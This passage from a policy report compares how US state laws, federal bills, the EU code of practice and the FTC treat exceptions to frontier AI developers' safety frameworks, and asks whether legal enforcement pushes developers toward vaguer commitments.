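| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
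| Section 406, for ethics codes | Yes; the exchanges require board approval | Within four business days; Nasdaq also requires reasons | None before the waiver | Depends on the enforcement action |
| California's SB 53, from 2026 | Through a clause in the framework or an amendment | Reasons for material amendments within 30 days; no separate notice of exceptions | None required | $1 million per violation |
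| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California | As in California, but an office may add requirements | None required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315, duties from 2028 | As in California | As in California; the auditor also reports material deviations and their rationale | Yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million, in the Senate's version |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Not covered | Not covered | Voluntary | None for declining verification |
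| EU code of practice | It must judge the risks acceptable before proceeding | Yearly record of non-adherence, with reasons; limited publication | AI Office oversight and, usually, outside testing | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
| White House accord | No known rule on exceptions | No known rule on exceptions | External auditor | None |
| FTC deception law | Yes, if it does not mislead customers | When silence would mislead | FTC investigation | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |

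### Does any rule require outside approval?

None of these rules requires a developer to get outside approval before making an exception. But once its duties apply, each of the three state laws prohibits any waiver that the developer's framework does not provide for, and nobody has the power to approve one. That is stricter than a system of outside approval. It can also be too strict, because a developer that needs to make a justified emergency repair must break the law to do so unless its framework already contains a suitable clause.

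A developer can avoid breaking its framework by amending it first, which requires no outside approval. The laws are therefore stricter about departures from a framework than about changes to it. A better rule might let an outside reviewer approve a short exception in an emergency and require developers to give advance notice of any amendment that would loosen a safeguard.

A bill in Congress would give the federal government stronger powers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A new official in the Commerce Department could license independent organisations to assess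 developers. The secretary could stop a dangerous exception, but a missing safeguard that adds a 1 percent risk of catastrophe over a year might not count as an imminent danger. Developers would not need permission for ordinary exceptions.

The June draft behind the bill shows how the audits might work. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), developers would have had to hire a licensed auditor every six months and provide full access to their records, staff and systems. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day breach could have cost $30 million, compared with $1 million in California if the court counted it as one violation.

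The bill could also remove existing protections. According to Trahan's office, it would bring the subject of the California, New York and Illinois laws under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress passed it soon, it could displace Illinois's audits before the first one took place. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, but the bill had apparently not become law by December 1. If it is still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will have to start again.

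Other proposals differ in how much they would let an outsider decide:

- In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make taking part in government testing a condition of release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes. Taking part in a test is not the same as having to pass it.
- On October 7, 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed independent audits to verify that developers meet federal safeguards before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. If a failed audit blocked the release, this would come close to outside approval, though only for departures from federal standards.
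- Also in October, Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* presents as part of a push for stronger federal oversight.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the form of their AI policy is still unclear and that the states may move faster. The law firm Crowell & Moring (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026) sees support in both parties for binding frameworks, but considers the timing and scope of any law uncertain while the Democrats control Congress and Trump is president.

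### Does legal force make frameworks vaguer?

A developer that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less. A prosecutor can check a promise to test for two weeks more easily than a promise to "test appropriately", which leaves the company room to argue. Rodrigues warns of the same incentive with ethics codes, but she says only that disclosure may lead companies to weaken them. The study of 200 companies measured disclosure, not whether codes became weaker.

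The evidence from AI developers is mixed. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause on February 24, 2026, less than eight weeks after California's SB 53 took effect. The timing fits the theory, but Anthropic gave other reasons, and competition was also putting pressure on its old promises. Some vague wording is also older than any of these laws. OpenAI promised safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk in April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53.

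Legal duties can also lead developers to make new safety commitments. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet such duties, and the risk tiers in that framework cover loss of control. Its older framework grades models as High or Critical but has no category for that risk. OpenAI may have added the new tiers because the European code calls for companies to define measurable risk tiers.

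A developer may write two documents instead of making one vaguer. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. This lets it put more ambitious promises in the policy, but it is uncertain whether this limits its legal duties to the compliance document. New York and Illinois define a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". An attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy also fits that definition. Even if a court disagreed, the ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk could still apply to the policy.

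To test the theory properly, researchers could count the promises in each framework that an outsider can check, such as those with a date, a number or a named test. They could compare how the count changed at developers covered by California's law and at similar developers outside it. There are few such developers, so even this comparison might not separate the law's effect from that of competition.

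Legislators can reduce developers' incentive to write vague frameworks by specifying what a framework must contain. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" helps, but its attorney general will have to decide whether "appropriate testing" is detailed enough. There would be much less room for dispute if a regulation required every framework to name its tests, the results that would block a release and the conditions for an exception.
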